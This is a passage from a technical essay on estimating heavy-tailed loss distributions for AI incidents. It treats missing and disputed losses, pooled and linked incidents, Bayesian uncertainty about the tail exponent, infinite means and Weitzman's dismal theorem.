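An analyst who knows that a settlement took place but not its amount can still use it, given a believable lower limit. The loss adds ln(L/x_m) to T, where L is the lower limit, but it does not add to the count n in the numerator, because its exact size is unknown. If three settlements in addition to the 20 losses were known only to exceed $5 million, the estimate would be

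α̂ = 20/(13.33 + 3 ln 5) = 1.10

with a mean of about 11 times the threshold. Leaving out the settlements because nobody knows the amounts would keep α at 1.5, which treats missing information as though it were evidence of a thin tail.

Adding one missing loss of $1 billion would have the largest effect of any correction in the table, lowering α to 1.04 and raising the mean to about 28 times the threshold. The corrected 95% interval for α would be 0.64 to 1.53, which barely includes the original estimate. If α were 1.5, the chance of finding a loss that large among 21 would be only about 1 in 1,500.

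An analyst should make this correction only for a loss that has happened. A disaster that is merely possible is not missing from the record, and the formula for α already allows for it. With 20 losses and a true α of 1.04, there is a 98% chance that none exceeds $1 billion. Adding an imaginary loss of that size as a precaution would bias the estimate of α downward.

Journalists probably wouldn't miss a billion-dollar loss entirely, but they might not recognise it as an AI incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents often produce plausible but wrong results while seeming to work normally. A company might discover the cost years later and attribute it to bad management. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up gradually rarely appears in them. A power law for individual incidents cannot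 cover such harm anyway, so the analyst would have to estimate it separately.

The effects of missing small losses and missing large ones can also cancel out. Adding both the ten losses of $1.1 million and the single loss of $1 billion gives an α of 1.46 and a mean of 3.2 times the threshold, almost the same as the original estimate. An analyst who found only half of the missing losses could therefore get a less accurate estimate than one who found none.

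### Disputed attribution

Many titles in the AI Incident Database contain the words "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly". Some incidents involve disputed facts, as in lawsuits claiming that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. Others involve technology that may or may not count as AI. Atherton lists a delivery van stranded on tidal mudflats after following GPS directions, and a bus navigation system that sent a double-decker to a low bridge, injuring seven people.

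If disputes are equally common at every size, leaving out the disputed losses lowers the estimated frequency of incidents but on average does not change α. Large losses are probably disputed more often, because the parties have more reason to contest the cause. Removing the largest of the 20 losses, about $9.5 million, raises α to 1.71 and lowers the mean by a fifth. When the attribution of a single loss changes the results this much, the analyst should give estimates with and without that loss.

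The amounts can also be disputed. If plaintiffs always claimed twice their true losses, α would stay the same, because doubling every loss doesn't change the ratios between them. But it would push losses between $500,000 and $1 million over the threshold, making large incidents look more frequent. If plaintiffs exaggerated larger losses by a larger factor, α would fall.

### Mixed systems and linked incidents

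A scam with a faked celebrity, a robotaxi crash and an agent that deletes a database have little in common except that they involve AI. Suppose ten of the 20 losses come from vehicles, with logarithms that sum to 5, and ten from chatbots, with logarithms that sum to 8.33. Fitting each group separately gives α estimates of 2 and 1.2, and means of 2 and 6 times the threshold. Because the groups are the same size, the overall mean is 4 times the threshold, whereas the pooled fit gives 3. Pooling different tails understates the mean, as ignoring uncertainty about α usually does.

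But an analyst cannot simply split the record into as many groups as possible. Even if both groups had the same true exponent, samples of ten would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Splitting is easiest to justify when something other than the losses themselves gives a reason to expect different exponents. For instance, a single vehicle can injure only a limited number of people, while a chatbot may give the same bad advice to millions.

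The chatbot example also shows that incidents may not be independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. Whoever keeps the record would have to decide whether to count this as one loss or thousands.

The answer depends on whose risk the analyst is estimating. A single business needs to know its own loss, while a reinsurer covering many businesses, or a government, needs the total from the shared fault. If five of the 20 losses were $1.5 million each and came from the same fault, merging them into one $7.5 million loss would lower α to 1.2 and double the mean loss. Merging ten such losses into one of $15 million would lower α to 0.92 and make the mean infinite. Merging also reduces the number of events, but with five linked losses the expected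 total still rises by about 60%.

### Change over time

All the estimates so far assume that past losses are a guide to future ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives evidence that incidents are becoming more common in total but rarer per unit of use. Its index of incidents involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. The decline remained when any one data source was removed, and in all but one case when two were removed.

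The fall is less informative than it looks because it rests on only three annual data points, and the incident index combines news reports and lawsuits with accounts that companies banned and content they reported to child-protection authorities. Some of those entries are harms that the companies prevented. The authors also suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would explain part of the decline. Even a real decline in how often incidents happen would not show whether the tail has become thinner. The incident index itself still nearly quadrupled because usage grew so quickly.

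The largest losses seem to be growing. The paper contrasts a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 with recent lawsuits over lost business contracts and wrongful deaths, and presents this as a sign that the tail may be thickening. But even if α stays the same, the largest loss tends to rise with the number of losses, n, roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). At α = 1.5, quadrupling the number of losses makes the largest about 2.5 times as big. The gap between a refund and a wrongful-death claim is much greater than that, but a few selected cases cannot show whether α has changed.

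Another possible explanation is that all losses are getting bigger because businesses trust AI with more valuable work. If every loss tripled and α remained at 1.5, about five times as many losses would exceed $1 million, but the average loss above that threshold would still be $3 million. An analyst would then need to raise the estimated frequency of losses above $1 million and leave the exponent unchanged.

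If the exponent is changing over time, the table's two groups of ten could represent older and newer losses instead of vehicles and chatbots. The pooled estimate of 1.5 would then describe neither period. The estimate for the next loss should be closer to the newer group's 1.2, which implies a mean of 6 times the threshold, but with ten losses the 95% interval for that exponent runs from 0.58 to 2.05. Using only recent data reduces the error from drift but increases sampling error.

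Recent data are also the least complete. Abraham and colleagues found that the autonomous-vehicle incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. The cost of a large loss may take years longer to emerge if it has to be established in court. The newest part of the record will therefore tend to lack large losses, which makes its estimated α too high and could hide a real thickening of the tail.

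### What reporting laws will add

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. These rules should make the largest losses harder to conceal, but they will add few data points. If α is 1.5, only one in 32,000 incidents above $1 million would reach the $1 billion threshold in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The reports also do not automatically become public, and an analyst can use them only if they include the size of the loss.

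The formula for α requires a complete record of losses above x_m and nothing below it, so an analyst can work with a high reporting threshold by setting x_m at the level where reporting becomes compulsory, but very few losses would remain. California's collision rule for autonomous vehicles is more useful for estimation because it has a low threshold and companies must also report the miles they drive, which lets researchers calculate a rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses combining mandatory reports above a threshold with voluntary channels and reports of near misses. For estimating α, those sources should stay separate, because a near miss has no loss to measure and voluntary reports are incomplete to an unknown degree.

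New reporting duties could also make AI incidents appear to be growing more dangerous when they aren't. If the duties added three previously concealed losses of $10 million each to the twenty-loss record, the estimate of α would drop from 1.5 to 1.14 without any change in the risk. Before accepting such a trend, an analyst would have to check whether losses of that size would have appeared in the older data.

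## Carrying the uncertainty into expected loss

Even with a complete record of 20 losses, an estimate of α = 1.5 would have a standard error of 0.34. Averaging over this uncertainty usually raises the expected loss above 3 times the threshold, which is the value if α is exactly 1.5, and the proof for a pure power law is short.

### Why a spread of exponents raises the tail

Fix a loss size x above the threshold and treat the exceedance probability as a function of α:

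(x/x_m)^(-α) = exp(−α ln(x/x_m))

Differentiating twice with respect to α gives

(ln(x/x_m))² × (x/x_m)^(-α)

which is positive for every x above x_m. The curve is therefore convex, falling steeply at low exponents and flattening out at high ones. On a convex curve, the average height of several points is never below the height at their average position, a fact called Jensen's inequality. So if an analyst replaces a single α with several possible values that have the same average, the chance of a loss above x goes up. With exponents of 1.2 and 1.8, for example, the chance of exceeding ten times the threshold is 6.3% and 1.6%. These average 3.9%, compared with 3.2% at α = 1.5.

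This holds at every loss size, which is enough to settle the matter for expected losses too. Let g(x) be any measure of harm that never falls as the loss grows. Its expected value is

E[g(X)] = g(x_m) + ∫ g′(x) P(X > x) dx

where the integral runs from x_m upward. No value of g′ is negative and every exceedance probability has risen, so the total can't fall. Setting g(x) = x gives the mean loss. The argument also covers a loss with a cap, the part of a loss that an insurance policy pays between two limits, and the square of a loss. It does not cover the chance that a loss lands inside a given range. With the same two exponents, the chance of a loss between $1 million and $2 million goes down slightly, from 65% to 64%, because more losses exceed $2 million.

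The proof for exceedance probabilities works for any positive exponents, but the mean is infinite if the analyst assigns any nonzero probability to an exponent of 1 or less.

### Taleb's propositions

Taleb's 2016 paper on uncertain exponents states the result in terms of moments. The p-th moment of a loss is the average of X^p, so the first moment is the mean and the second is the average squared loss. For a power law it is

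E[X^p] = x_m^p × α/(α − p)

when α is above p, and infinite otherwise. Taleb's first proposition extends the result for the mean to higher moments. Making α random raises the p-th moment if the average of α stays the same and every possible value is above p. For the second moment, every exponent must be above 2, which the twenty-loss example does not satisfy.

The second proposition concerns the average size of losses above a very high level K. Under a fixed exponent of 1.5, this average is always 3K. If α is instead equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, and K is $100 million, about 94% of the losses above K come from the lower exponent. The average loss above K is then about $578 million instead of $300 million. As K rises, the average approaches 6K, the value for an exponent of 1.2 alone.

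Uncertainty about α raises the estimated frequency and size of huge losses. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) shows that this uncertainty widens the gap between the probability of crossing a level and the expected payoff beyond it, especially when α is low. In the example, the chance of a loss above $100 million rises by a factor of 2.1, while the amount such losses contribute to the average loss per incident rises by a factor of about 4, from $0.30 million to $1.22 million. A forecaster who reports only the probability will miss much of the increase in expected loss.

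Taleb's results are exact for a pure power law and approximate for distributions that follow one only in the far tail. He also considers the capped distribution that he and Cirillo fitted to war deaths. In that distribution, α affects the scale as well as the tail, so the short proof above does not apply. Taleb reports that the mean appears convex in α for the exponents tested, which are around one half, but this is a numerical check, not a general proof.

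### Bayesian tail probabilities

Taleb's propositions take the spread of α as given, whereas a Bayesian analyst gets it from the data and a prior. *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates* (Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi, 2023) uses the same convexity argument to explain why Bayesian estimates of tail probabilities tend to be higher than plug-in estimates.

One of their examples uses the exponential distribution. Because ln(X/x_m) is exponential under a power law, their formula carries over directly. They use Jeffreys's prior, a standard choice when there is no outside information, which here gives each α a weight proportional to 1/α. The predictive distribution is then

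P(X > x) = (1 + ln(x/x_m)/T)^(-n)

where n is the number of losses and T is the sum of their logarithms, as before. The posterior for α is a gamma distribution, a skewed bell shape that starts at zero, with average n/T and variance n/T². In the twenty-loss example these are 1.5 and 0.1125. The average is the same as the plug-in exponent, so the differences in this table come entirely from the spread.

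| Loss greater than | Plug-in, α = 1.5 | Predictive, 20 losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 35% | 36% | 1.03 |
| $10 million | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.3 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 378 | 2.6 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 7.5 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 255,000 | 124 |

The predictive tail here ends up heavier than any power law, and the uncapped mean is infinite, because there is no lowest possible exponent. If only two exponents were possible, the predictive tail would eventually follow the lower one.

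The Bayesian estimate is higher than the plug-in estimate for sufficiently large power-law losses whenever the posterior gives some probability to exponents below the plug-in value, but it may not be higher closer to the threshold. Shen and colleagues conclude that it is always higher, which is too strong. Jensen's inequality compares the Bayesian estimate with the probability at the average α, whereas the plug-in method uses the maximum-likelihood α, which may be different. They argue that this difference becomes negligible for extreme losses. But the advantage from convexity also shrinks towards zero as the loss size grows, and they do not show which shrinks faster.

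The paper's motivating case is a disaster in Venezuela in December 1999, when more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, argue that the event was much more plausible than earlier analyses had suggested. Shen and colleagues reproduce return periods (the average wait for a day that wet) calculated without the 1999 data.

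| Model of annual maximum rainfall | Plug-in return period | Bayesian return period |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (assumes a thin tail) | 17.6 million years | 2.17 million years |
| Generalized extreme value (estimates the tail's shape) | 4,280 years | 660 years |

Accounting for uncertainty about the parameters shortened the return period by a factor of 6.5 under the more flexible model. Allowing a heavier tail shortened the plug-in estimate by a factor of about 4,100. So the choice between methods can matter in practice, and the choice of distribution can matter far more. The comparison does not prove that 660 years is correct, since researchers chose this case because the disaster had already happened.

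### The mean depends on the shape of the uncertainty

To get a finite mean without a cap, Taleb keeps every exponent above 1 by giving α − 1 a distribution that covers only positive numbers. He works out the lognormal and gamma cases. When both are set to match the twenty-loss example, with an average α of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1125 (the standard error squared), they give quite different mean losses.

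In the lognormal case, ln(α − b) follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where b is the lowest exponent allowed. Writing ᾱ for the average exponent, Taleb's formula for the mean loss is

mean = x_m × (ᾱ + e^(σ²) − b)/(ᾱ − b)

For b = 1, the factor e^(σ²) equals 1 + 0.1125/0.5² = 1.45, and the mean is (1.5 + 1.45 − 1)/0.5 = 3.9 times the threshold.

This formula gives the correct mean loss only when b = 1, because the mean loss depends on the average of 1/(α − 1), while the formula uses the average of 1/(α − b). With b = 1.2 and the same average and variance, the formula gives a mean loss of 8.5 times the threshold. The correct figure is 3.5 times, and 8.5 is impossible because any exponent above 1.2 gives a mean below 6 times the threshold.

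If α − 1 follows a gamma distribution instead, with s as the standard deviation of α, the mean loss is

mean = x_m × (1 + (ᾱ − 1)/((ᾱ − 1)² − s²))

which comes to 4.6 times the threshold. An analyst would get the same mean by assuming that α is equally likely to be 1.16 or 1.84, one standard deviation either side of the average.

| Uncertainty about α | Chance that α is below 1.1 | Chance that α is below 1.05 | Mean loss, as a multiple of x_m |
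|---|---|---|---|
| None, α = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| α − 1 lognormal | 1.0% | 0.03% | 3.9 |
| α − 1 gamma | 4.9% | 1.2% | 4.6 |

The gap between 3.9 and 4.6 comes from exponents just above 1. Under the gamma distribution, α has about a 5% chance of being below 1.1, but those values account for 22% of the mean loss. Under the lognormal, they have a 1% chance and account for 3%. The mean loss at α = 1.05 is 21 times the threshold, so moving even one percentage point of probability there noticeably changes the overall mean.

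With fewer losses the disagreement becomes extreme. If the estimate is still 1.5 but comes from ten losses, the lognormal gives a mean of 4.8 times the threshold and the gamma gives 21 times. With nine losses the lognormal mean is only 5 times the threshold, while the gamma mean is infinite. Every possible exponent is still above 1 and gives a finite mean, but the gamma puts so much probability close to 1 that the average of those means is infinite.

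The average and variance of α therefore do not determine the adjusted mean. An analyst who reports only "α = 1.5 with a standard error of 0.34" leaves out the shape of the distribution, which changes the adjusted mean by almost 20%, or much more in a smaller sample. The 20 losses do not fully determine that shape. In both the lognormal and the gamma, the probability density falls to zero as α approaches 1, but the likelihood for these losses does not require that.

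### Higher moments rise more

Uncertainty about α raises the second moment of the loss more than the mean, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest losses, whose probabilities rise most when α is uncertain. If α is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.5, instead of a certain 3, the mean rises by 2% and the second moment by 22%.

Without a cap, the second moment in the twenty-loss example is infinite, because the exponent is probably below 2. A cap of 1,000 times the threshold, or $1 billion, makes every moment finite, even under the Jeffreys posterior, which gives about a 5% probability to exponents of 1 or less. Under that posterior, the effects on a capped loss are as follows.

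| Measure of a loss capped at $1 billion | Plug-in, α = 1.5 | With uncertainty about α | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2.94 million | $3.77 million | 1.28 |
| Second moment, in units of ($1 million)² | 123 | 497 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | $10.7 million | $22.0 million | 2.1 |

Someone who needs only the average cost of an incident would adjust it by about a quarter, but an insurer also has to consider how much losses vary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that, for the same expected loss, an insurer needs a much larger capital buffer when losses are more variable. If the tail is heavy enough, diversification stops helping, because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to cover it.

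### From one incident to a year of incidents

Expected annual harm also depends on how often incidents happen. Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, as their starting point for AI catastrophes. In this model, events arrive at random at a fixed average rate, and each has a severity drawn independently from the same distribution. The expected annual total is the rate multiplied by the mean severity.

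Any factor that inflates the mean loss per incident inflates the expected annual loss by the same factor. With five incidents a year above the threshold, the plug-in estimate of annual loss is $15 million. The estimate rises to $19.5 million if α − 1 is lognormal and to about $23 million if α − 1 is gamma.

The effect does not shrink when many incidents are added up, as Taleb shows for sums of power-law losses. Random differences between individual losses partly cancel in a large total, but an error in α applies to all of them at once. With a known exponent, the variance of the annual total is the rate multiplied by the second moment, so using the capped figures above would raise it fourfold. The shared error adds further variance, because all of the year's losses could come from a heavier tail than expected.

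### When the effect is small

In the lognormal case with b = 1, the mean is exactly the plug-in mean at ᾱ plus x_m × s²/(ᾱ − 1)³. Substituting the usual standard error, α/√n, turns this into a simple inflation factor:

inflation factor = 1 + α/(n(α − 1)²)

Doubling the number of losses halves the increase in expected loss. An exponent closer to 1 enlarges the increase far more than having fewer losses does. In the gamma case, the increase follows the same pattern but rises more sharply.

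| Average α | Number of losses | Inflation factor, lognormal | Inflation factor, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 2.5 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 100 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.60 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Where the two columns agree, the shape of the uncertainty matters little, at least for the mean. With 100 losses and an α of 1.5, either shape adds 6% or 7% to the mean, less than many of the gaps in the incident records would add.

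Uncertainty about α can substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe even when it has little effect on the mean. With 100 losses and an estimated α of 1.5, averaging over the Jeffreys posterior instead of using the point estimate raises the chance of a loss above $1 billion by 65%. With 20 losses and an estimate of 3, that chance rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 1.5 million. The mean barely changes in the second case because losses above $1 billion contribute almost nothing to it under either method.

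### When the effect reverses

The proof compares an uncertain α with a fixed α equal to its mean. If the analyst's mean for α is higher than the plug-in exponent, including uncertainty can lower the estimate.

Yu (2009), in *Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures*, gives a general result that applies to power laws. For these, averaging over exponents raises every exceedance probability if and only if the average exponent is no higher than the plug-in value. If the average is higher, the predictive probabilities are lower than the plug-in ones near the threshold, but they exceed the plug-in ones further out if there is any chance of an exponent below the plug-in value.

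A flat prior, for example, gives equal weight to all positive values of α. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) shows that the posterior then peaks at the maximum-likelihood estimate. But the posterior is skewed, so its average is higher, at (n + 1)/T, or 1.575 in the twenty-loss example. The predictive probability of a loss above $2 million is 34.5%, compared with a plug-in probability of 35.4%, and it stays below the plug-in probability up to about $3.9 million. The chance of a loss above $1 billion still rises about fivefold.

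A more informative prior can lower the mean as well. Suppose outside evidence of thinner tails raises the average α from 1.5 but leaves the variance at 0.1125. In the lognormal case, the adjusted mean falls to the original plug-in figure of 3 times the threshold when the average α reaches about 1.64, and to 2.5 times the threshold when it reaches 1.8. Most of this reduction comes from the new evidence about α. The remaining uncertainty still keeps the mean above 2.25 times the threshold, which is what it would be if α were known to be 1.8.

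The size of the increase also depends on the choice of plug-in exponent. The increase to the lognormal figure of 3.9 is 16% instead of 30% when measured from the bias-corrected plug-in mean of 3.35. The adjusted estimate is the same in both cases, so an inflation factor means little unless the analyst also states the baseline.

Some software reports ξ = 1/α, and an analyst might spread the uncertainty evenly around the estimate of ξ. The exponential example in Shen and colleagues applies here, because ln(X/x_m) is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. The exceedance probability is convex in 1/α only where ln(x/x_m) is more than 2/α, which at α = 1.5 means losses above 3.8 times the threshold. If ξ is equally likely to be one standard error above or below 0.667, the corresponding exponents are 1.23 and 1.93. Their average is 1.58, so the analyst has unintentionally raised the average α.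 The chance of a loss above $2 million falls to 34.5%, while the mean loss rises to 3.75 times the threshold.

How well a Bayesian calculation predicts depends on its details, including the prior. Smith (1997) compares the usual Bayesian method mathematically with a crude maximum-likelihood plug-in and finds that the Bayesian method may do worse. A more general Bayesian specification reverses that result in most cases.

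Rytgaard's point that plug-in estimates can be too high on average over repeated samples applies beyond reinsurance. Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, shows this for the capital that banks hold against losses from fraud, failed systems and similar events. The quantity being estimated is the annual loss that a bank should exceed only once in a thousand years. In one simulation with a true value of $391 million, 1,000 plug-in estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. Opdyke treats the excess as a bias and proposes an estimator that lowers the average estimate.

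## When an infinite mean cannot be ruled out

If an analyst estimates α at 1.5 from 20 losses and uses Jeffreys's prior, there is about a 5% chance that α is 1 or less, which is enough to make the overall average loss infinite. The average can still be infinite even if the analyst assumes that α is above 1.

### Deriving the predictive distribution

The predictive formula in the previous section comes from Jeffreys's prior, which weights each α in proportion to 1/α. Before any data arrive, an exponent between 0.5 and 1 is therefore as plausible as one between 1 and 2. As a function of α, the likelihood of n losses is proportional to α^n e^(−αT), where T is the sum of their logarithms. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior density

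p(α) = T^n α^(n−1) e^(−αT) / Γ(n)

which is a gamma distribution. The factor T^n/Γ(n) makes the total probability equal to one.

Write L for ln(x/x_m). If α were known, the chance that the next loss exceeds x would be e^(−αL). Averaging this over the posterior gives

P(X > x) = T^n/Γ(n) × ∫ α^(n−1) e^(−α(T+L)) dα = (T/(T + L))^n = (1 + ln(x/x_m)/T)^(−n)

because the integral over all positive α equals Γ(n)/(T + L)^n. In the twenty-loss example, this is what made a loss above $1 billion 7.5 times as likely as the plug-in estimate.

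Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, derives the same formula and gives a good reason to use this prior. Suppose an analyst wants the level that the next loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding. In the twenty-loss example, the plug-in answer is 100 times the threshold and the predictive answer is 245 times. Across many separate samples of 20 losses, the next loss would exceed the plug-in level about once in 378 cases and the predictive level exactly once in 1,000, whatever the true α. The guarantee for the predictive level requires an exact power law with a known threshold, and it covers probabilities but not means.

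### Why the mean is infinite

The mean loss equals x_m plus the area under the exceedance curve above x_m. In terms of L this is

mean = x_m × (1 + ∫ e^L (1 + L/T)^(−n) dL)

with L running from zero to infinity. The first factor grows exponentially, while the second shrinks only as a power of L. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the area is infinite for every n. Collecting more losses delays the point where the exponential wins but never removes it.

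The product of the two factors falls until L reaches n − T, then rises. In the twenty-loss example, it starts rising at L = 6.67, which corresponds to a loss about 790 times the threshold. Insurers often divide a loss into layers, such as the part between $10 million and $100 million, and calculate the average cost of each. With the threshold at $1 million, the layer from $100 million to $1 billion adds $0.56 million to the mean. The next layer, up to $10 billion, adds $0.58 million, and the one after that adds $0.75 million. Under the plug-in exponent, these three layers would add $0.14 million, $0.04 million and $0.01 million.

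With 100 losses and the same estimate of 1.5, the turn comes at about 3 × 10^14 times the threshold, or $300 quintillion. The mean is still mathematically infinite, but only because of losses far larger than all the money in the world. The chance that α is 1 or less also drops to about 1 in 12,000. An infinite mean is therefore a practical problem mainly when the sample is small or the estimated exponent is close to 1.

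The formula also implies that the apparent exponent falls as losses get larger. At a loss of size x, the predictive curve falls like a power law with exponent n/(T + L). This exponent equals the average α under the analyst's beliefs after learning that one more loss had exceeded x. In the example, it falls from 1.5 at the threshold to 1 at 790 times the threshold and 0.8 at 100,000 times the threshold.

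### Restricting α to values above 1

Banks faced this problem when regulators asked them to hold capital against the worst annual loss in a thousand years. In *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, Shevchenko simulates a bank with about ten losses a year, drawn from a lognormal distribution. The bank should hold about 4,900 units of capital. The table compares plug-in and Bayesian estimates as the record of losses grows.

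| Losses on record | Plug-in capital | Bayesian capital |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 101 | 2,400 | 3,800 |
| 150 | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| 391 | 3,700 | 4,100 |
| 4,003 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

These figures come from a single simulated history. Over 100 histories, the gap between the two methods still averaged about 10% of the true figure after roughly 400 losses. Shevchenko uses a flat prior here, and flat priors tend to give a wide gap. Expert opinion or outside data could narrow it.

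Capital of this kind is a quantile, a level that losses exceed with a stated probability, and quantiles stay finite even when the mean is infinite. For power-law losses, Shevchenko advises anyone who wants a finite predicted mean to restrict the prior on the tail exponent to values above 1.

Restricting the exponent to values above 1 does not make the overall mean finite. In the twenty-loss example, the posterior density just above 1 is about 0.44 after this restriction. Exponents between 1.0001 and 1.001 then have a combined probability of only 0.04%, but their means run from about 1,000 to 10,000 times the threshold x_m, so they add about one x_m to the overall mean. Exponents between 1.00001 and 1.0001 are a tenth as probable and have means ten times as large, so they add about the same amount. There are infinitely many such bands between 1 and any exponent above it, so the overall mean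 is infinite.

In general, the mean is infinite whenever the posterior density of α is positive at 1, because near that point the average behaves like p(1) × ∫ dα/(α − 1), which diverges. To get a finite mean without a cap, an analyst needs either a density that falls to zero fast enough as α approaches 1 or a floor on α strictly above 1. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, choose a floor. In the twenty-loss example, the result depends on the floor as follows:

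| Lowest α allowed | Share of the posterior discarded | Mean loss, as a multiple of x_m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19% | 3.1 |
| 1.1 | 11% | 3.5 |
| 1.01 | 5.7% | 4.6 |
| 1.001 | 5.3% | 5.6 |
| 1.0001 | 5.2% | 6.7 |
| Just above 1 | 5.2% | infinite |

No sample of 20 losses could distinguish a floor of 1.01 from one of 1.0001, yet the choice changes the mean by almost half. A high floor can exclude plausible exponents. Shevchenko and Wüthrich use a floor of 2 in their worked example, where it hardly matters because an expert expects an exponent of about 5. In the 20-loss example, the same floor would discard 92% of the posterior and lower the mean to 1.85 times the threshold.

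An analyst who calculates the mean by simulation may not notice that it is infinite. Suppose a program draws exponents from the posterior, keeps those above 1 and averages the corresponding means. Every run gives a finite answer, typically about 6 times the threshold with 1,000 draws, 8 times with 100,000 and 10 times with 10 million. Rerunning the program with many more draws is an easy way to check, although the increase is slow enough to look like ordinary simulation error. With 100 losses, by contrast, moving the exponent's floor ten times closer to 1 adds less than 1% of the threshold, so the simulated mean would be stable for practical purposes.

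Assuming α is above 1 is also an empirical claim. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list published exponents below 1 for losses from nuclear accidents and for most bank business lines in one dataset. They accept that the world's money is finite but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that adding a bound can give varying or misleading results.

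The decision to share risk can also depend on whether α is above or below 1. Suppose two businesses face independent losses and agree to split the total equally. This multiplies each business's probability of a very large loss by about 2^(1−α), making such a loss 29% less likely at α = 1.5 but 15% more likely at α = 0.8. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) discusses a stronger result for independent power-law losses with infinite means, in which sharing never makes a loss above any given size less likely. An insurer that discards exponents below 1 to keep its calculation finite would also be assuming that pooling makes very large losses less likely.

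### The lowest possible exponent

The floor has so much influence because the lowest exponent controls the far tail. Taleb proved this in 2012 for a finite list of possible exponents. Give each exponent α_i a probability w_i, so that the predictive tail is the sum of terms w_i (x/x_m)^(−α_i). Now divide the whole sum by the term with the lowest exponent, α_1. Every other term becomes

(w_i/w_1) × (x/x_m)^(−(α_i − α_1))

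and shrinks to zero as x grows, however small w_1 is. Only the lowest exponent is left.

For a continuous range of exponents, *Heavy-Tailed NGG Mixture Models* (2022) shows that the tail has the lowest exponent in the range. So if the posterior has a floor at 1.01, the predictive tail has an exponent of 1.01 and the predictive mean is finite. *Aggregation of Dependent Risks in Mixtures of Exponential Distributions and Extensions* (2017) derives the tail when there is no floor and the exponents follow a gamma distribution. The density of that tail falls as 1/x times a power of the logarithm of x, as it does in the predictive formula.

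Taleb concludes that the exponent of the far tail "does not even require estimation". This is true only if the analyst already knows which exponents are possible, and 20 losses provide almost no evidence about that. Taleb also writes that a higher estimation variance means a lower true exponent, but how much an analyst knows affects only the predictive distribution, not the true exponent. The paper's practical advice to change the exposure so that the far tail no longer matters is sounder. An insurer can do this by writing a limit into its policies, but a government responsible for everyone affected does not have that option.

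### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers C, future consumption after climate damage. In the simplest version, ln C is normally distributed with a known mean and an unknown spread s. The analyst has n observations and a prior for s proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over the posterior for s turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution. The chance of a very low ln C then shrinks only as a power of its distance from the mean, instead of faster than exponentially.

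Weitzman assumes that when consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk, so it is worth more when people have less. As ln C falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power of |ln C|. The expected value of one guaranteed unit in the future is therefore infinite, which implies that people today should give up almost anything to provide it. The dismal theorem extends this result to a wide class of distributions for ln C.

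The twenty-loss calculation works the same way. The unknown scale is 1/α, the mean of ln(X/x_m), and Jeffreys's prior for α is the same as Weitzman's prior for the scale with k = 1. Averaging over the unknown scale gives the logarithm of the loss a power-law tail. Converting the logarithm back to dollars means exponentiating it, and the exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks, so the mean loss is infinite.

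A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean even when the exponent is known. With a normal distribution, every known value of s gives a finite answer, and the infinity comes only from averaging over s. An analyst who replaces the power law with a lognormal distribution to avoid an infinite mean can therefore still get one. The lognormal's mean is finite if its spread is known, but if the spread is unknown and has Weitzman's prior, the predicted mean loss is infinite.

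To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If η is 2, the minimum is 1% of present consumption when this value is 100 times annual consumption per person, and 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. More data bring the answer closer to the truth if the minimum is fixed, but for any given amount of data, lowering the minimum raises the answer without limit. Weitzman argues that a finite answer does not solve the problem, because it depends on a minimum nobody knows how to set.

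### Which objections apply to losses in deaths or money

Several of Weitzman's critics object to features specific to climate change. The blog post *Marty Weitzman* (2019) argues that Weitzman's statistical model does not describe how scientists study climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is a single unknown constant, and studies of it are not random draws from a distribution. This is a reasonable objection to Weitzman's example, but it does not apply to incident losses. They are repeated outcomes whose distribution the analyst is estimating, so if anything the model suits them better than it suits the climate.

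#### The prior

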